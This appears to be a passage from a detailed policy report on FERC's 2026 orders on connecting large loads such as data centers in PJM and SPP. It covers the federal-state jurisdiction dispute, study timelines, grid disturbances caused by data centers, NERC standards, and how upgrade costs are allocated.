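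NARUC also had a practical concern. State commissions balance the interests of households, small businesses and industry when they set retail rates, and they would lose control over part of that balance if FERC regulated a service for only the largest customers. NARUC added that customers can take part in state proceedings and can elect their state regulators or influence who is appointed.

Pennsylvania's commission classified the connection of loads as local distribution, which Congress reserved to the states. The Pennsylvania PUC (2025) quoted FERC's own statement in Order No. 888 that states have jurisdiction over delivery to end users even where no one can identify any local distribution facilities. That statement supports state jurisdiction even when a data center connects straight to a high-voltage line, where the term "local distribution" seems odd. It therefore weakens the argument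 that such a connection is federal simply because of its voltage.

Regulators in PJM's region objected that nearly all loads connect through a retail provider or similar entity. *Initial Comments* (2025), from the Organization of PJM States (OPSI), argued that the Act gives FERC no authority over these entities when they connect loads. It also warned that reopening the division of authority would take longer than seeking an approach acceptable to both FERC and the states.

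The states' consumer advocates cited older Supreme Court decisions in NASUCA's *Initial Comments* (2025), including a 1964 case in which the Court wrote that Congress wanted a "bright line easily ascertained" between federal and state jurisdiction. In the 2016 demand response case, however, the Court acknowledged that wholesale and retail markets are closely linked. A federal rule can therefore affect retail customers without crossing into state jurisdiction.

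All 19 state commissions that commented on the DOE proposal raised concerns about jurisdiction, according to the *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*. These concerns came both from states with competitive retail markets, such as Pennsylvania and Ohio, and from states with traditional utilities, such as Georgia and Mississippi.

### How FERC and the companies replied

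FERC met several of these objections by narrowing its claim. It did not order any utility to sell transmission to a data center, which should avoid the ban in section 212(h). It directed its proposals at transmission customers, so it matters less that a data center connects through a retail provider, because FERC regulates the transmission service that the provider buys.

Commissioner See wrote that FERC meant to support the states' work, not override it. Commissioner Chang invited state regulators to tell FERC if its preliminary findings still raised jurisdictional concerns. White & Case took her invitation as a sign that FERC expects further debate and possible challenges.

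Data center and generation companies mostly worried about delay. Talen Energy, which owns power plants, warned that the DOE proposal would lead to litigation between FERC and the states and delay new generation. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, asked for a "measured approach" that respected the historic balance between federal and state authority. Meta preferred guidance, best practices and some minimum standards to a detailed national rule, which might slow utilities that already connected data centers efficiently. Equinix, a data center operator, took no position on who had jurisdiction but urged the authorities to coordinate.

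NARUC chose these examples to support its case, so they may overstate the industry's caution. Companies also wanted clearer procedures. FERC cited Microsoft and Vistra, a generating company, among the commenters concerned about study delays or the lack of a defined process in PJM. These positions are compatible because a developer with $9 billion tied up in a 300 MW site wants a predictable study but gains little from a federal rule that a court might overturn two years later.

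### A data center that buys its own transmission

If state law lets a 300 MW data center buy transmission separately from its energy, the data center itself qualifies as an eligible customer. It would then deal with the federal study rules directly rather than through a supplier. FERC wrote that its findings on studies apply to such requests, and *New York v. FERC* strongly supports that position because the Court upheld federal authority over this kind of service. The state would still decide which companies could sell energy to the data center.

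A state that wanted less federal involvement could avoid this situation by keeping its large customers on bundled service, unless the utility voluntarily offered unbundled transmission.

FERC would still have a role when a utility adds a large load to its existing network service as a bundled customer, because FERC's definition of service on behalf of large loads includes such customers. FERC's legal position is less certain here, because the Supreme Court in 2002 accepted FERC's decision not to regulate bundled transmission but did not decide how far FERC's authority could extend.

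The Large Public Power Council, a group of large publicly owned utilities, warned in its comments on the DOE proposal that a federal claim over bundled transmission could let FERC regulate part of retail rates. FERC can answer that it regulates only the service the utility takes from PJM, not what the utility charges the data center. Since most data centers buy transmission through a retail seller, this argument may matter more than the one about unbundled service.

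### A switch that cuts off a retail customer

FERC also expressed concern that PJM's tariff does not require transmission customers to let PJM disconnect large loads remotely when reliability is at risk, such as in emergencies that could harm transmission equipment. The supplier would have to make the disconnection possible and pay for the equipment needed for it, but the data center would lose power. The supplier would probably need a clause allowing this in its retail contract or in a state-approved tariff, and states regulate the terms of retail sales.

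FERC can argue that this is a condition of using the transmission grid. A sudden problem at a very large load can affect everyone connected nearby, and grid operators already direct utilities to cut off customers in emergencies to prevent wider blackouts. The demand response case also supports FERC's argument, because the Court upheld a federal rule that influenced how much electricity retail customers used.

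But unlike demand response, this requirement would be mandatory. If a state commission refused to approve the necessary clause, the supplier might have to violate the federal tariff, defy the state or turn the data center away. FERC did not explain how it would resolve such a conflict. Federal law prevails over conflicting state law only when FERC is acting within its authority, so a court would first have to decide whether FERC had the authority to impose the requirement.

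FERC's case is probably strongest for short disconnections that protect transmission equipment. It is harder to defend when an operator disconnects data centers because the region has too little generation, since states have authority over resource planning. In June 2026, PJM was developing a plan to curtail some new large loads before calling on demand response from other customers. That plan comes closer to the limit of federal authority.

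## How would a request for a large load be studied in 60 to 90 days?

FERC's claim of authority depends heavily on the study that precedes transmission service. Companies complained to FERC that these studies are slow and hard to predict, and FERC's preliminary view is that operators and transmission owners should finish them within 60 to 90 calendar days. PJM's tariff does not define a large load, so FERC began by suggesting a definition.

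### Which loads count as large

In the PJM order, FERC suggested treating a load as large if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is a new commercial or industrial customer.
2. It occupies a single site, behind one or more points of interconnection with the grid.
3. Its peak load is 50 MW or more.
4. It connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts (kV).
5. It is not part of a co-location arrangement with a generator.

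The second condition stops a developer from avoiding the rules by running four 40 MW connections to one campus.

To set the size threshold, FERC relied on comments about the DOE proposal. State bodies in Nebraska and New Mexico proposed 50 MW, while the Michigan utility DTE and the transmission company ITC recommended a figure between 50 and 100 MW.

Many accounts of the orders wrongly give the threshold as 20 MW, the figure in the DOE proposal that prompted them. The number was already familiar because FERC's standard procedures for connecting large power plants apply above 20 MW.

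Three hypothetical sites show how the suggested definition would work, and how it differs from the one SPP already uses:

| Site | FERC's suggested definition | SPP's definition |
|---|---|---|
| New 45 MW data center on a 138 kV line | Not large | Not large |
| New 60 MW data center on a 69 kV line | Not large, because the voltage must exceed 69 kV | Large, because the threshold at 69 kV or below is 10 MW |
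| Existing factory on a 138 kV line that adds 60 MW | Unclear | Large, because increases count |

PJM's transmission owners told FERC that demand at many data centers starts low and rises much higher as the sites expand. If the developer of the 45 MW site plans to reach 90 MW in a second phase, the answer depends on which peak counts, and FERC did not specify. FERC did not define "single site" either, so a developer with 45 MW buildings on two neighboring plots might claim to have two small sites.

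The 60 MW site would connect at exactly 69 kV. FERC wrote the test as "greater than 69 kV," which excludes the site, although Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) gives it as "at least 69 kV," which would include it. The exclusion is odd in engineering terms, because lower-voltage lines generally carry less power, so a 60 MW load uses a larger share of their capacity. SPP added its 10 MW threshold because a load's effect varies with voltage and 69 kV lines are common in much of its region.

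The expansion is the hardest case. A factory that has bought power for 30 years is not a "new" customer in the ordinary sense. But FERC wrote that its proposals cover "new, modified, or additional" transmission service, including growth in demand that a supplier reports. That phrase describes the service, not the load, so it does not settle whether the expansion counts as new. An operator could remove that doubt by copying SPP's wording, which expressly includes an "increase in commercial or industrial load." It is also unclear whether the 50 MW test would apply to the added demand or to the factory's total.

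The developer of the 45 MW site might not mind falling outside the definition. It would have no right to a 90-day study, but it would also avoid the fees, financial commitments and operating duties that FERC wants for large loads.

### From application to report

The applicant would normally be the data center's supplier. FERC set out the following steps as examples.

The supplier could apply at any time. Currently, applicants for new service may have to wait for PJM's next study cycle.

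The applicant would pay a non-refundable fee and then meet "readiness requirements that escalate at distinct phases of the study process." These could be milestones, financial commitments or both. FERC did not set amounts or list the milestones. For example, a grid operator might ask for proof of an option on the land at the start, a deposit before the detailed engineering work, and a larger deposit before the final phase.

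The supplier would also describe how the data center will use power and disclose any "substantially similar" request pending for the same customer. FERC noted that ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, proposed a similar rule in March 2026. Disclosure would depend on the developer's honesty, because a developer can approach different utilities through different suppliers, and each supplier knows only what the developer tells it.

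The engineers would then study whether the grid can carry the load and remain stable as its demand changes. Some data centers can change their demand by a large amount within seconds, which an ordinary factory rarely does. FERC also wants the engineers to account for any limits the customer is willing to accept on its power use, since these may reduce the network upgrades needed.

At the end of the study, the supplier would receive a report listing the network upgrades and the equipment that would serve only the data center. The report would give a nonbinding, good-faith estimate of the cost and construction time for both. If it estimated $40 million and the work cost $60 million, the supplier could not use the report alone to hold the owner to the lower figure.

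FERC wrote that it did not want to change who does the studies in PJM's area, so it would largely be up to the transmission owners' engineers to meet the deadline. FERC asked owners that already have suitable procedures to explain them and consider adding them to the tariff.

### How speculative requests slow everyone

Suppose three developers each ask for 300 MW near the same substation, but only one will build. The engineers have to study all three requests. With 900 MW in the model, an existing line overloads, so they conclude that a new line is needed, and the developer who will build has to wait for it. When the other two withdraw, the engineers must repeat the study, and they may find that the new line was never necessary.

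Commissioner Rosner wrote that current rules give data centers an incentive to "shop around" for the fastest and cheapest place to connect. A request costs little compared with a year's delay, so developers benefit from applying to several utilities and dropping the slower ones. But each duplicate request takes up engineers' time and may inflate demand forecasts, which can raise prices for other customers.

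SPP has published some of the best evidence on the scale of the problem. SPP's *Submission of Tariff Revisions to Add the High Impact Large Load Processes* (2025) compares the requests it received for loads of 100 MW or more with the amount that led to signed agreements:

| Year of request | Requested (MW) | Signed (MW) | Share signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,198 | 1,498 | 47% |
| 2022 | 10,842 | 4,600 | 42% |
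| 2023 | 4,817 | 858 | 18% |
| 2024 | 6,305 | 200 | 3% |

Over the four years, customers signed agreements for about 28% of the megawatts they had requested. The other 72% was not necessarily speculative, because SPP took the figures from a report dated April 2025, when many of the 2024 requests were probably still under study or negotiation. Some serious developers may also have given up because of slow studies, which doubtful requests may have helped cause. SPP suggested that requests fell after 2022 partly because it could not study and connect large loads quickly enough.

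The figures for 2021 and 2022 are more informative because those customers had more time to sign. Still, more than half of the capacity they requested had no agreement.

Fees alone are unlikely to solve this. A $10,000 fee, or even a $100,000 one, is negligible to a developer planning a $9 billion data center. Commitments that grow at each stage could work better, particularly if they required a developer to control the land or put several million dollars at risk. But they could also exclude smaller companies that have a sound project but less cash, so it matters whether developers must meet milestones or put up money.

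### What the clock covers

The 60-to-90-day limit applies to the study, not to construction. A developer with a 300 MW project could receive its report on day 90 and learn that its own substation will take two years to build and a necessary transmission line will take eight. The operator would have met the deadline, even though the data center could not get firm service until the line was finished.

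A quick answer helps the developer even when it is bad news. The developer can look for another site before spending much on the first, reduce the request to what the existing lines can carry, or accept interruptible service while it waits. If the study took nine months, the developer would learn about the eight-year line, and could start on these alternatives, about half a year later.

FERC did not make entirely clear when the 60 to 90 days begin. In one passage, it refers to a study within 60 to 90 days "of receiving the request." Elsewhere, it applies the limit to the study process that ends in the report. If an application arrives with data missing, the two readings could differ by several weeks. FERC also did not explain why it gave a range for a maximum, but an operator that took 90 days would presumably comply.

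The PJM order does not suggest a penalty for a late study, although customers could complain to FERC that the operator had violated its tariff.

### SPP's process as a model

FERC took much of this from SPP, whose process for "high impact large loads" took effect on January 15, 2026. In a statement accompanying FERC's January decision, Commissioner Rosner praised SPP's "pragmatic steps" and appealed to transmission providers elsewhere in the country.

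SPP already had two procedures for studying new loads. One is for suppliers that have enough generation to serve their forecast demand, and the other is for suppliers that do not and must count on planned generation. A large load still goes through one of these. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition* (2026), SPP added up to three studies:

| Study | Who requires it | What it examines | Payment in advance |
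|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery point study | SPP, for every large load | Whether lines overload, and how much current would flow in a short circuit | $10,000 fee and $100,000 deposit |
| Electromagnetic transient study | SPP, if the first study finds weaknesses that the load causes | Very fast disturbances in voltage and current | $200,000 deposit |
| Supplemental load connection study | The local transmission owner, if it considers one necessary | Effects on the owner's own system | $25,000 deposit |

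Engineers need the electromagnetic transient study because ordinary models are too coarse to capture some of the problems data centers cause. The power electronics in a data center can respond to a voltage dip within thousandths of a second. If hundreds of megawatts of load switch off together, or start to rise and fall rhythmically, they can disturb equipment across a wide area. The study simulates these events in very small time steps, which requires a lot of computing and a detailed model of the customer's equipment.

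The fee and deposits come to $335,000 if a project needs all three studies. SPP and the transmission owner refund any unspent deposits and bill the customer for any costs above them. SPP argued that the payments would discourage highly speculative requests, and FERC agreed. That seems optimistic for the largest projects, since $335,000 is less than 0.004% of the cost of a $9 billion data center, and the developer may get some of it back. SPP is much stricter with companies that want to connect a generator quickly to serve a large load. They must post security of $8,000 per megawatt, or $2.4 million for 300 MW.

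SPP has 90 days to complete the delivery point study, starting when it has the signed study agreement, the data and the deposit. The customer has 30 days to return the agreement and the deposit, so it could wait about four months between receiving the agreement and receiving the report. If SPP cannot finish in time, it must notify the customer and the transmission owner and estimate how much longer it needs. FERC's January order gives no separate deadline for the electromagnetic transient study, which starts only if the delivery point study finds a weakness.

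SPP's study establishes where and how a large load can connect. According to SPP's filing, the process does not grant transmission service, which the customer must still request separately. SPP publicly called the arrangement a "90-day study-and-approval process," according to the American Public Power Association, which could mislead a developer into thinking that approval includes transmission service.

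FERC cited the design of SPP's process as an example but gave no figures on completed studies. The process was only five months old at the time. The Solar Energy Industries Association had urged SPP to report periodically on how well the process was working, but SPP replied that this was unnecessary because it already monitors all its services. Regular reports would have been useful to the other five operators, which now have to decide whether they can meet the same deadline.

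FERC's suggestions for PJM also go beyond SPP's process. As FERC described it in January, SPP's process does not require disclosure of duplicate requests, and the only later payments are deposits for further studies. An operator that copied SPP would therefore still have to address some of FERC's concerns.

### Getting more from existing lines

A new line can take ten years, so a fast study is most useful if it finds something quicker to build. FERC wants every large-load study to consider what it calls alternative transmission technologies, also known as grid-enhancing technologies. Its list includes the following:

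| Technology | What it does |
|---|---|
| Dynamic line ratings | Set a line's limit from current weather, since wind and cold air let it carry more without overheating |
| Advanced conductors | Replace the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more power and sag less |
| Tower lifting | Raises the wires so that they can run hotter and sag without coming too close to the ground |
| Power flow control devices | Push power from crowded lines onto lines with room |
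| Transmission switching | Opens or closes connections to route power around a bottleneck |
| Static VAR compensators and static synchronous compensators | Use electronics to keep voltage steady |
| Synchronous condensers | Use large spinning machines to support voltage and steady the grid |
| Voltage source converters | Convert between alternating and direct current and control the flow precisely |

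Two groups that promote these technologies, the WATT Coalition and the Advancing Modern Powerlines Coalition, told FERC that the technologies can often add capacity within one to three years. A data center takes about as long to build. The groups have an interest in a favorable estimate, but FERC found in earlier rules that these technologies are often faster and cheaper than traditional upgrades.

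Commissioner Chang cited a project in San Jose, where PG&E installed power flow control devices that reduced overloads by up to 34% and allowed it to deliver another 100 MW of firm power through a crowded substation. Chang also cited Alliant Energy and the American Transmission Company, which saved customers about $24 million in a year by switching lines to relieve congestion. The San Jose project is more relevant here because it made room for new demand. Its 100 MW would cover a third of a 300 MW request, so a large campus might need several such measures or a new line as well.

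Dynamic line ratings, which change with the weather, add the least capacity on hot, still afternoons, when demand is often at its peak. A data center that runs day and night needs the capacity then too, so these ratings may not be enough for firm service. They suit a load that can cut its use for a few hours. New conductors, by contrast, add capacity in all weather.

FERC would require the engineers to evaluate these technologies in every case, even if the customer did not ask, and to model them accurately. If the owner chose a traditional upgrade instead, the report would have to show that the alternatives were not feasible or "would not result in lower costs or a faster timeline." An alternative is not feasible if it would leave a reliability violation unresolved or fail the relevant planning criteria.

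FERC emphasized that it was "not mandating the use" of any of the eight types in the table. An owner could reject all of them if it explained why. Commissioner See described the goal as respecting engineers' judgment while protecting customers from avoidable costs, which could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Requiring an explanation makes sense because owners earn a return on what they invest, so a $100 million line earns them more than a $10 million device.

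FERC's wording does not make clear how an owner must treat an alternative that is faster but more expensive. Suppose a set of devices would be ready in 18 months but cost more than a line that would take six years. The owner could argue that the devices do not lower costs, and the developer could reply that they are faster. The developer's reading seems to fit the wording better, because an alternative that is either faster or cheaper has an advantage the owner must address. Even so, the owner would only have to explain its choice, and FERC did not say who would judge whether the explanation was good enough. It asked for comments on whether to require more.

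### Is 90 days realistic?

FERC named four companies that asked for a 60-day limit: Constellation, which sells power; EDF Power Solutions and Critical Loop, which develop energy projects; and Tract, which prepares sites for data centers. None of them would have to carry out the studies. FERC listed PJM and SPP among the commenters that pointed to SPP's 90-day timeline or otherwise supported 90 days. This suggests at least two grid operators considered 90 days workable for some kind of study, though neither had yet tested it on the full list of requirements that FERC proposed in June.

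SPP also warned that its additional studies take "significantly more time and resources" than ordinary ones. FERC would add an evaluation of alternative technologies and, for some loads, a study of flexible operation within the same 90 days. New York would face a particularly large change because its studies take about nine months.

In a rolling process, several requests may also arrive for the same area within a few weeks, and each result then depends on whether the earlier projects go ahead. Engineers can study the requests one at a time and repeat the work when someone withdraws, or they can wait and study them together. FERC faced the same problem with power plants, and in Order No. 2023 it moved them from individual studies to group studies. FERC did not explain how a 90-day rolling process for loads would avoid the repeated studies that had delayed generators.

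Some grid operators have since proposed longer periods, at least for studies that also cover generation. MISO wants 120 days to study loads above 200 MW paired with new generation in the same zone (usually a single state), according to *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026). PJM's proposed joint review of loads and generators would take a year. These studies cover more than the one FERC described, so their length does not prove that 90 days is too short for a load alone. But a developer that needs both the grid connection and the new generation before opening would have to plan around the longer period.

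## What would a large load have to do once it is connected?

In the PJM order, FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff also lacks "ongoing operational requirements" for transmission customers that serve large loads. FERC's examples of such requirements include hourly forecasts, limits on sudden changes in demand, and equipment for disconnecting a site remotely.

### Why data centers can disturb the grid

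The American grid's alternating current stays at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), as long as supply matches demand. When a large load suddenly stops drawing power, the grid has too much generation and the frequency rises. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Large enough swings can damage equipment or set off further disturbances.

An AI data center's demand can swing within seconds because thousands of chips training one model compute in step, then pause together to exchange results. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory reliability standards for FERC's approval, has observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" (*Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). Operators have little or no time to respond to these swings.

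Many data centers can also disconnect from the grid at the same moment. When a line breaks or equipment fails, the resulting short circuit, or fault, lowers the voltage nearby until automatic breakers isolate the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Data centers can switch to backup power to protect their computers and cooling from such dips. If dozens switch together, the grid operator loses as much demand as a city uses, without warning.

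### The loss of 1,500 MW in July 2024

NERC's *Incident Review* describes one such event. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a device that protects against voltage surges failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, causing a permanent fault. Breakers disconnected the line and then reconnected it to test whether the fault had gone, as utilities often program them to do. The utility had set three attempts at each end of the line, which led to six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage in the area fell to 25–40% of normal.

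The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centers, when the data centers' own controls switched them to backup power. The utility had not disconnected them. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations, and none lost more than 85 MW.

How quickly a site returns to the grid depends on its backup system. Batteries usually carry the load through the dip and return it to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some sites use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and their staff typically have to switch back by hand. Some data centers also have a control that counts disturbances. It is typically set to move the site to backup after three disturbances within a minute, and the site stays there until someone reconnects it manually. In Virginia, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then dropped off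 and stayed off for hours.

The grid withstood the sudden loss of demand. Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage. But planners had historically prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of this much demand.

Another loss followed in the same area on February 17, 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

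### A larger loss in July 2026

On July 22, 2026, about five weeks after FERC issued its orders, PJM lost roughly 3,800 MW of data center load, its largest such event. Wharton (2026) presented the preliminary findings with Dominion, the local utility, in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. A wire had pulled free on a 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused a connection to overheat. The breakers worked as designed.

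Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The net loss was a little smaller than the sum, presumably because some load was already returning. Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM brought generation and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes NERC allows, and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

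This event is more worrying than the one in 2024 because its first loss helped cause the second. It also removed almost 4% of PJM's demand at that hour. The individual peaks of the two data center clusters involved add up to about 6,400 MW, so a larger loss is possible even before any new sites open.

### NERC's alerts and new standards

In September 2025, NERC recommended practices for studying and operating large loads. It issued a stronger alert on May 4, 2026. That alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), reports that replies to the earlier recommendations showed grid companies generally lacked sufficient processes. It lists seven "Essential Actions" and gave the companies until August 3 to answer 33 questions about them. The companies face no penalties for failing to carry out the actions, according to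 the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

In its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued on July 16, FERC gave NERC until December 31 to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", which include data centers and cryptocurrency mines. FERC also told NERC to write rules for registering the companies responsible for these loads. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

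NERC planned to use this first phase mainly for connection requirements and the data engineers need for their models. A later standard, which PJM expects in 2027, is meant to set the minimum disturbances that a data center must withstand. Until then, tariffs and utilities' own connection rules are the main ways to impose that requirement.

### The duties, and who pays for them

SPP already has most of the duties that FERC listed for PJM. FERC accepted them in January 2026, along with SPP's study process:

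| Duty | What it helps prevent | Who pays, in FERC's PJM order | SPP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly forecasts | Running too many or too few power plants | Not specified | The supplier forecasts each hour's load |
| Live metering | Misjudging current demand | Not specified | The supplier sends load data in real time |
| Fast monitoring equipment | Missing brief disturbances and oscillations | Transmission customer | The transmission owner installs it before service starts, at the customer's expense |
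| Remote disconnection | Damage to transmission equipment | Transmission customer | The transmission operator can disconnect the load |
| Ramp limit | Changes too fast for power plants to follow | Not specified | 20 MW per minute, up or down, unless otherwise directed |
| Ride-through | Many sites leaving the grid together | Not specified | The customer follows a separate technical document |
| Controls and protection systems | Drawing more power than the service allows | Not specified | The load may not draw power without appropriate transmission service |

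Where FERC did not say who pays, the supplier would have to arrange compliance and would probably pass the cost on to the data center.

**Forecasts and monitoring.** Operators can usually predict demand from the weather, the season and the time of day. A data center's demand may depend on when a company starts a training run, which only the company knows. If a supplier forecasts 300 MW and the site draws 100 MW, the operator may run a power plant that isn't needed. SPP's market monitor supported the new rules but was concerned that large loads had no incentive to make their required hourly forecasts accurate.

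Conventional grid meters typically report every few seconds, so they could have missed all of the 2024 dips. FERC therefore suggested phasor measurement units, which take dozens of precisely timed readings a second. Engineers can use the data to detect oscillations and work out afterwards which sites disconnected and why.

**Ramp limits.** Under a limit of 20 MW per minute, a 300 MW site needs 15 minutes to go from zero to full power, and a 1 GW campus needs 50. That is a minor inconvenience at startup, but the limit could be hard to meet during operation. If a training job's demand fell by 60 MW in two seconds, that would be a rate of 1,800 MW per minute, or 90 times the limit. The developer could smooth the swing with batteries or by keeping the chips busy with useless calculations, which would waste some electricity.

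If SPP measured the rate by comparing demand only at the start and end of each minute, a swing that reversed within seconds would not count. The limit also applies to each site separately, so ten sites could together add 200 MW in a minute.

Ramp limits also help after a disturbance. NERC warned that data centers returning from backup all at once could unbalance the grid again. It advised operators to agree on reconnection rates in advance.

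A load **rides through** a disturbance if it stays connected, or returns promptly, when voltage or frequency briefly leaves its normal range. Batteries can power the computers during a voltage dip, so many battery-backed sites may be able to comply largely by changing settings. Sites with flywheels and diesel engines could need more expensive changes.

SPP keeps its detailed ride-through requirements outside the tariff and plans to change them as NERC or FERC clarifies its own requirements. SPP can therefore update its requirements without a new tariff filing, but developers have less certainty about what equipment to buy.

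**Remote disconnection and protection.** If a failure overloads a line near a 300 MW data center, the grid operator may have only minutes to relieve it. Disconnecting the data center with a remote switch is faster and more certain than making a phone call. FERC wants PJM's tariff to state when PJM may use the switch, for example in emergencies that threaten transmission equipment.

FERC's last item, controls and protection systems, matters most for loads that accept limits on their electricity use in return for faster service. The equipment would automatically keep a site's demand below the agreed level.

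### How a duty on the supplier reaches the data center

FERC would impose these duties on the data center's supplier, as the transmission customer, once the supplier had a transmission service agreement with PJM. FERC wants standard terms in that agreement because it is concerned that PJM might not be able to enforce the duties without them.

Suppose a 300 MW data center repeatedly breaks its ramp limit. PJM has no service agreement with the data center, so it would take action against the supplier. The supplier could hold the data center responsible if their retail contract or a state-approved tariff contained the same limit. A supplier that signed a retail contract without that limit might be liable for behavior it could not control. With standard terms, suppliers would at least know in advance which duties they need to pass on.

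NERC's standards could apply to data centers more directly. Under its draft registration rules, the owner and operator of a qualifying site would register with NERC themselves. Their duties under the standards would not depend on a retail contract, because Congress gave FERC and NERC authority over users of the bulk power system for reliability purposes.

Existing data centers are a large gap in the tariff approach. SPP exempts loads that were already operating unless they expand, and FERC's suggested definition for PJM covers only new customers. The sites that dropped off in July 2026 were already connected, so duties limited to future customers would not have prevented that event. SPP's market monitor argued that the requirements should apply to existing large loads immediately, or that SPP should at least have a way to include them soon. NERC's draft registration threshold depends on a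 site's size and voltage, not its age.

FERC's suggested threshold of 50 MW may also be too high to cover many of the load points that dropped off in 2024. They lost an average of about 25 MW each, although several at the same site might together have reached the threshold.

### Data center operators' concerns

Data center owners told NERC that their controls are meant to protect computers and cooling equipment from voltage disturbances. Enchanted Rock, which supplies on-site generation, told FERC that large customers aim to have power available between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. The higher figure allows only about five minutes of interruption a year. An owner with that target could see three voltage dips in a minute as the start of a blackout, so staying on backup power is the cautious choice.

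PJM thinks the settings are too cautious. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its Operating Committee, said data centers were "too sensitive to the kind of voltage that they like" and should have stayed connected in July, because the breakers had cleared the fault normally. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances. It approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. PJM now wants requirements for data centers, and filed them with FERC on November 16 (PJM, 2026).

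Utilities could also reduce the problem by considering sensitive loads when they program breakers to reclose, as NERC advised. In 2024, a pause of more than a minute before the second round of attempts would have limited the dips to two in the first minute, too few to trigger the typical counting control. But customers may then wait longer for power after a temporary fault.

Developers may also worry that strict rules will delay construction, but Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, argues that Texas's ride-through standard has not slowed the market, since the first facilities built to it are about to open. Alan Cooper is chief executive of ON.energy, an energy storage company with a commercial interest in such rules. Facilities that have not yet opened also cannot show how well they will ride through a real fault.

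No one who filed comments in the SPP case opposed the operating duties. This is weak evidence that data center companies accept them, because FERC's list of parties included no such companies.

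## Who pays when the grid is upgraded for a data center?

When a data center in PJM's area needs network upgrades, all transmission customers in the local zone usually share the cost. They pay more if the data center is smaller than planned or never opens. To limit this risk in all six regions, FERC proposed a public record of the upgrades that large loads require, and a cost recovery agreement with a guaranteed minimum payment.

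### How the cost reaches other customers

A transmission owner recovers the cost of an upgrade over several decades. Each year, its revenue requirement includes the upgrade's depreciation, interest, taxes and upkeep, plus a return for shareholders. Suppliers in the zone share that requirement according to their peak demand.

PJM's tariff has a stricter rule for new service requests. According to FERC, an eligible customer that files one must pay for all the upgrades PJM would not otherwise have needed. But a supplier that only amends its existing network service avoids this rule, and the cost of the upgrades goes into the rate for the whole zone.

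Large loads can also help create the need for regional lines, whose costs are spread more widely. For major regional lines built for reliability, PJM charges half the cost to all zones in proportion to their peak demand. It charges the other half to the zones estimated to use the line, based on a model of power flows. Suppose a line built mainly for data centers in Virginia costs $100 million a year. A New Jersey zone with 5% of PJM's demand would owe $2.5 million a year from the first half, even if the model showed that the zone did not use the line.

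### A worked example

A hypothetical zone has a peak of 10,000 MW and a revenue requirement of $600 million, so its rate is $60,000 per megawatt a year. A supplier asks for service for a new 500 MW data center, and the upgrades will cost $48 million a year.

If the data center arrives as planned, the revenue requirement rises to $648 million and the peak to 10,500 MW, making the rate about $61,700. The data center's supplier pays about $31 million, and existing customers pay $17 million more than before to cover the rest of the upgrade cost.

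If the data center never arrives, the $648 million falls on the original 10,000 MW. The rate rises to $64,800, and existing customers pay the whole $48 million. The table also shows what happens if only 200 MW arrives, and what two kinds of minimum payment would achieve:

| Case | Rate per MW | Paid for the new load | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 MW arrives | $61,700 | $31 million | $17 million more |
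| Only 200 MW arrives, no agreement | $63,500 | $13 million | $35 million more |
| Nothing arrives, no agreement | $64,800 | Nothing | $48 million more |
| Nothing arrives, minimum is 500 MW times $61,700 | $61,700 | $31 million | $17 million more |
| Nothing arrives, minimum is the full upgrade cost | $60,000 | $48 million | No change |

These sums are small for each household. If a home uses 3 kilowatts at the peak and the state passes the charge on in proportion, the household pays about $5 more a year if the data center arrives and $14 more if it doesn't. But many data centers are expected in some zones. Ten like this one, all arriving as planned, would raise the rate to $72,000 and add $36 a year to that household's bill.

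A new load can also lower the rate. In this zone, existing customers break even if the upgrades cost $30 million a year, which is what the data center would pay for its 500 MW at the old rate. If they cost only $10 million, existing customers save about $19 million, because the data center helps pay for lines that were already there. *Federal Transmission Pricing Volume 2* (Meyer, Kershaw and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies, makes this point about large loads in general. It concludes that the effect on other customers depends on where a load connects, how well the owner plans the upgrades, and how regulators divide the cost.

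Existing customers can also pay more if a data center takes years to reach full demand. If the upgrades are ready at the start but the data center adds 100 MW a year for five years, existing customers would pay about $60 million more over those five years than if it had opened at full demand.

### What the minimum payment would cover

FERC preliminarily found that the minimum payment should depend on the megawatts of service that the supplier requested. The simplest version is the requested megawatts times the rate. In the example, existing customers would then pay the same $17 million whether the data center was built as planned, scaled back, or cancelled.

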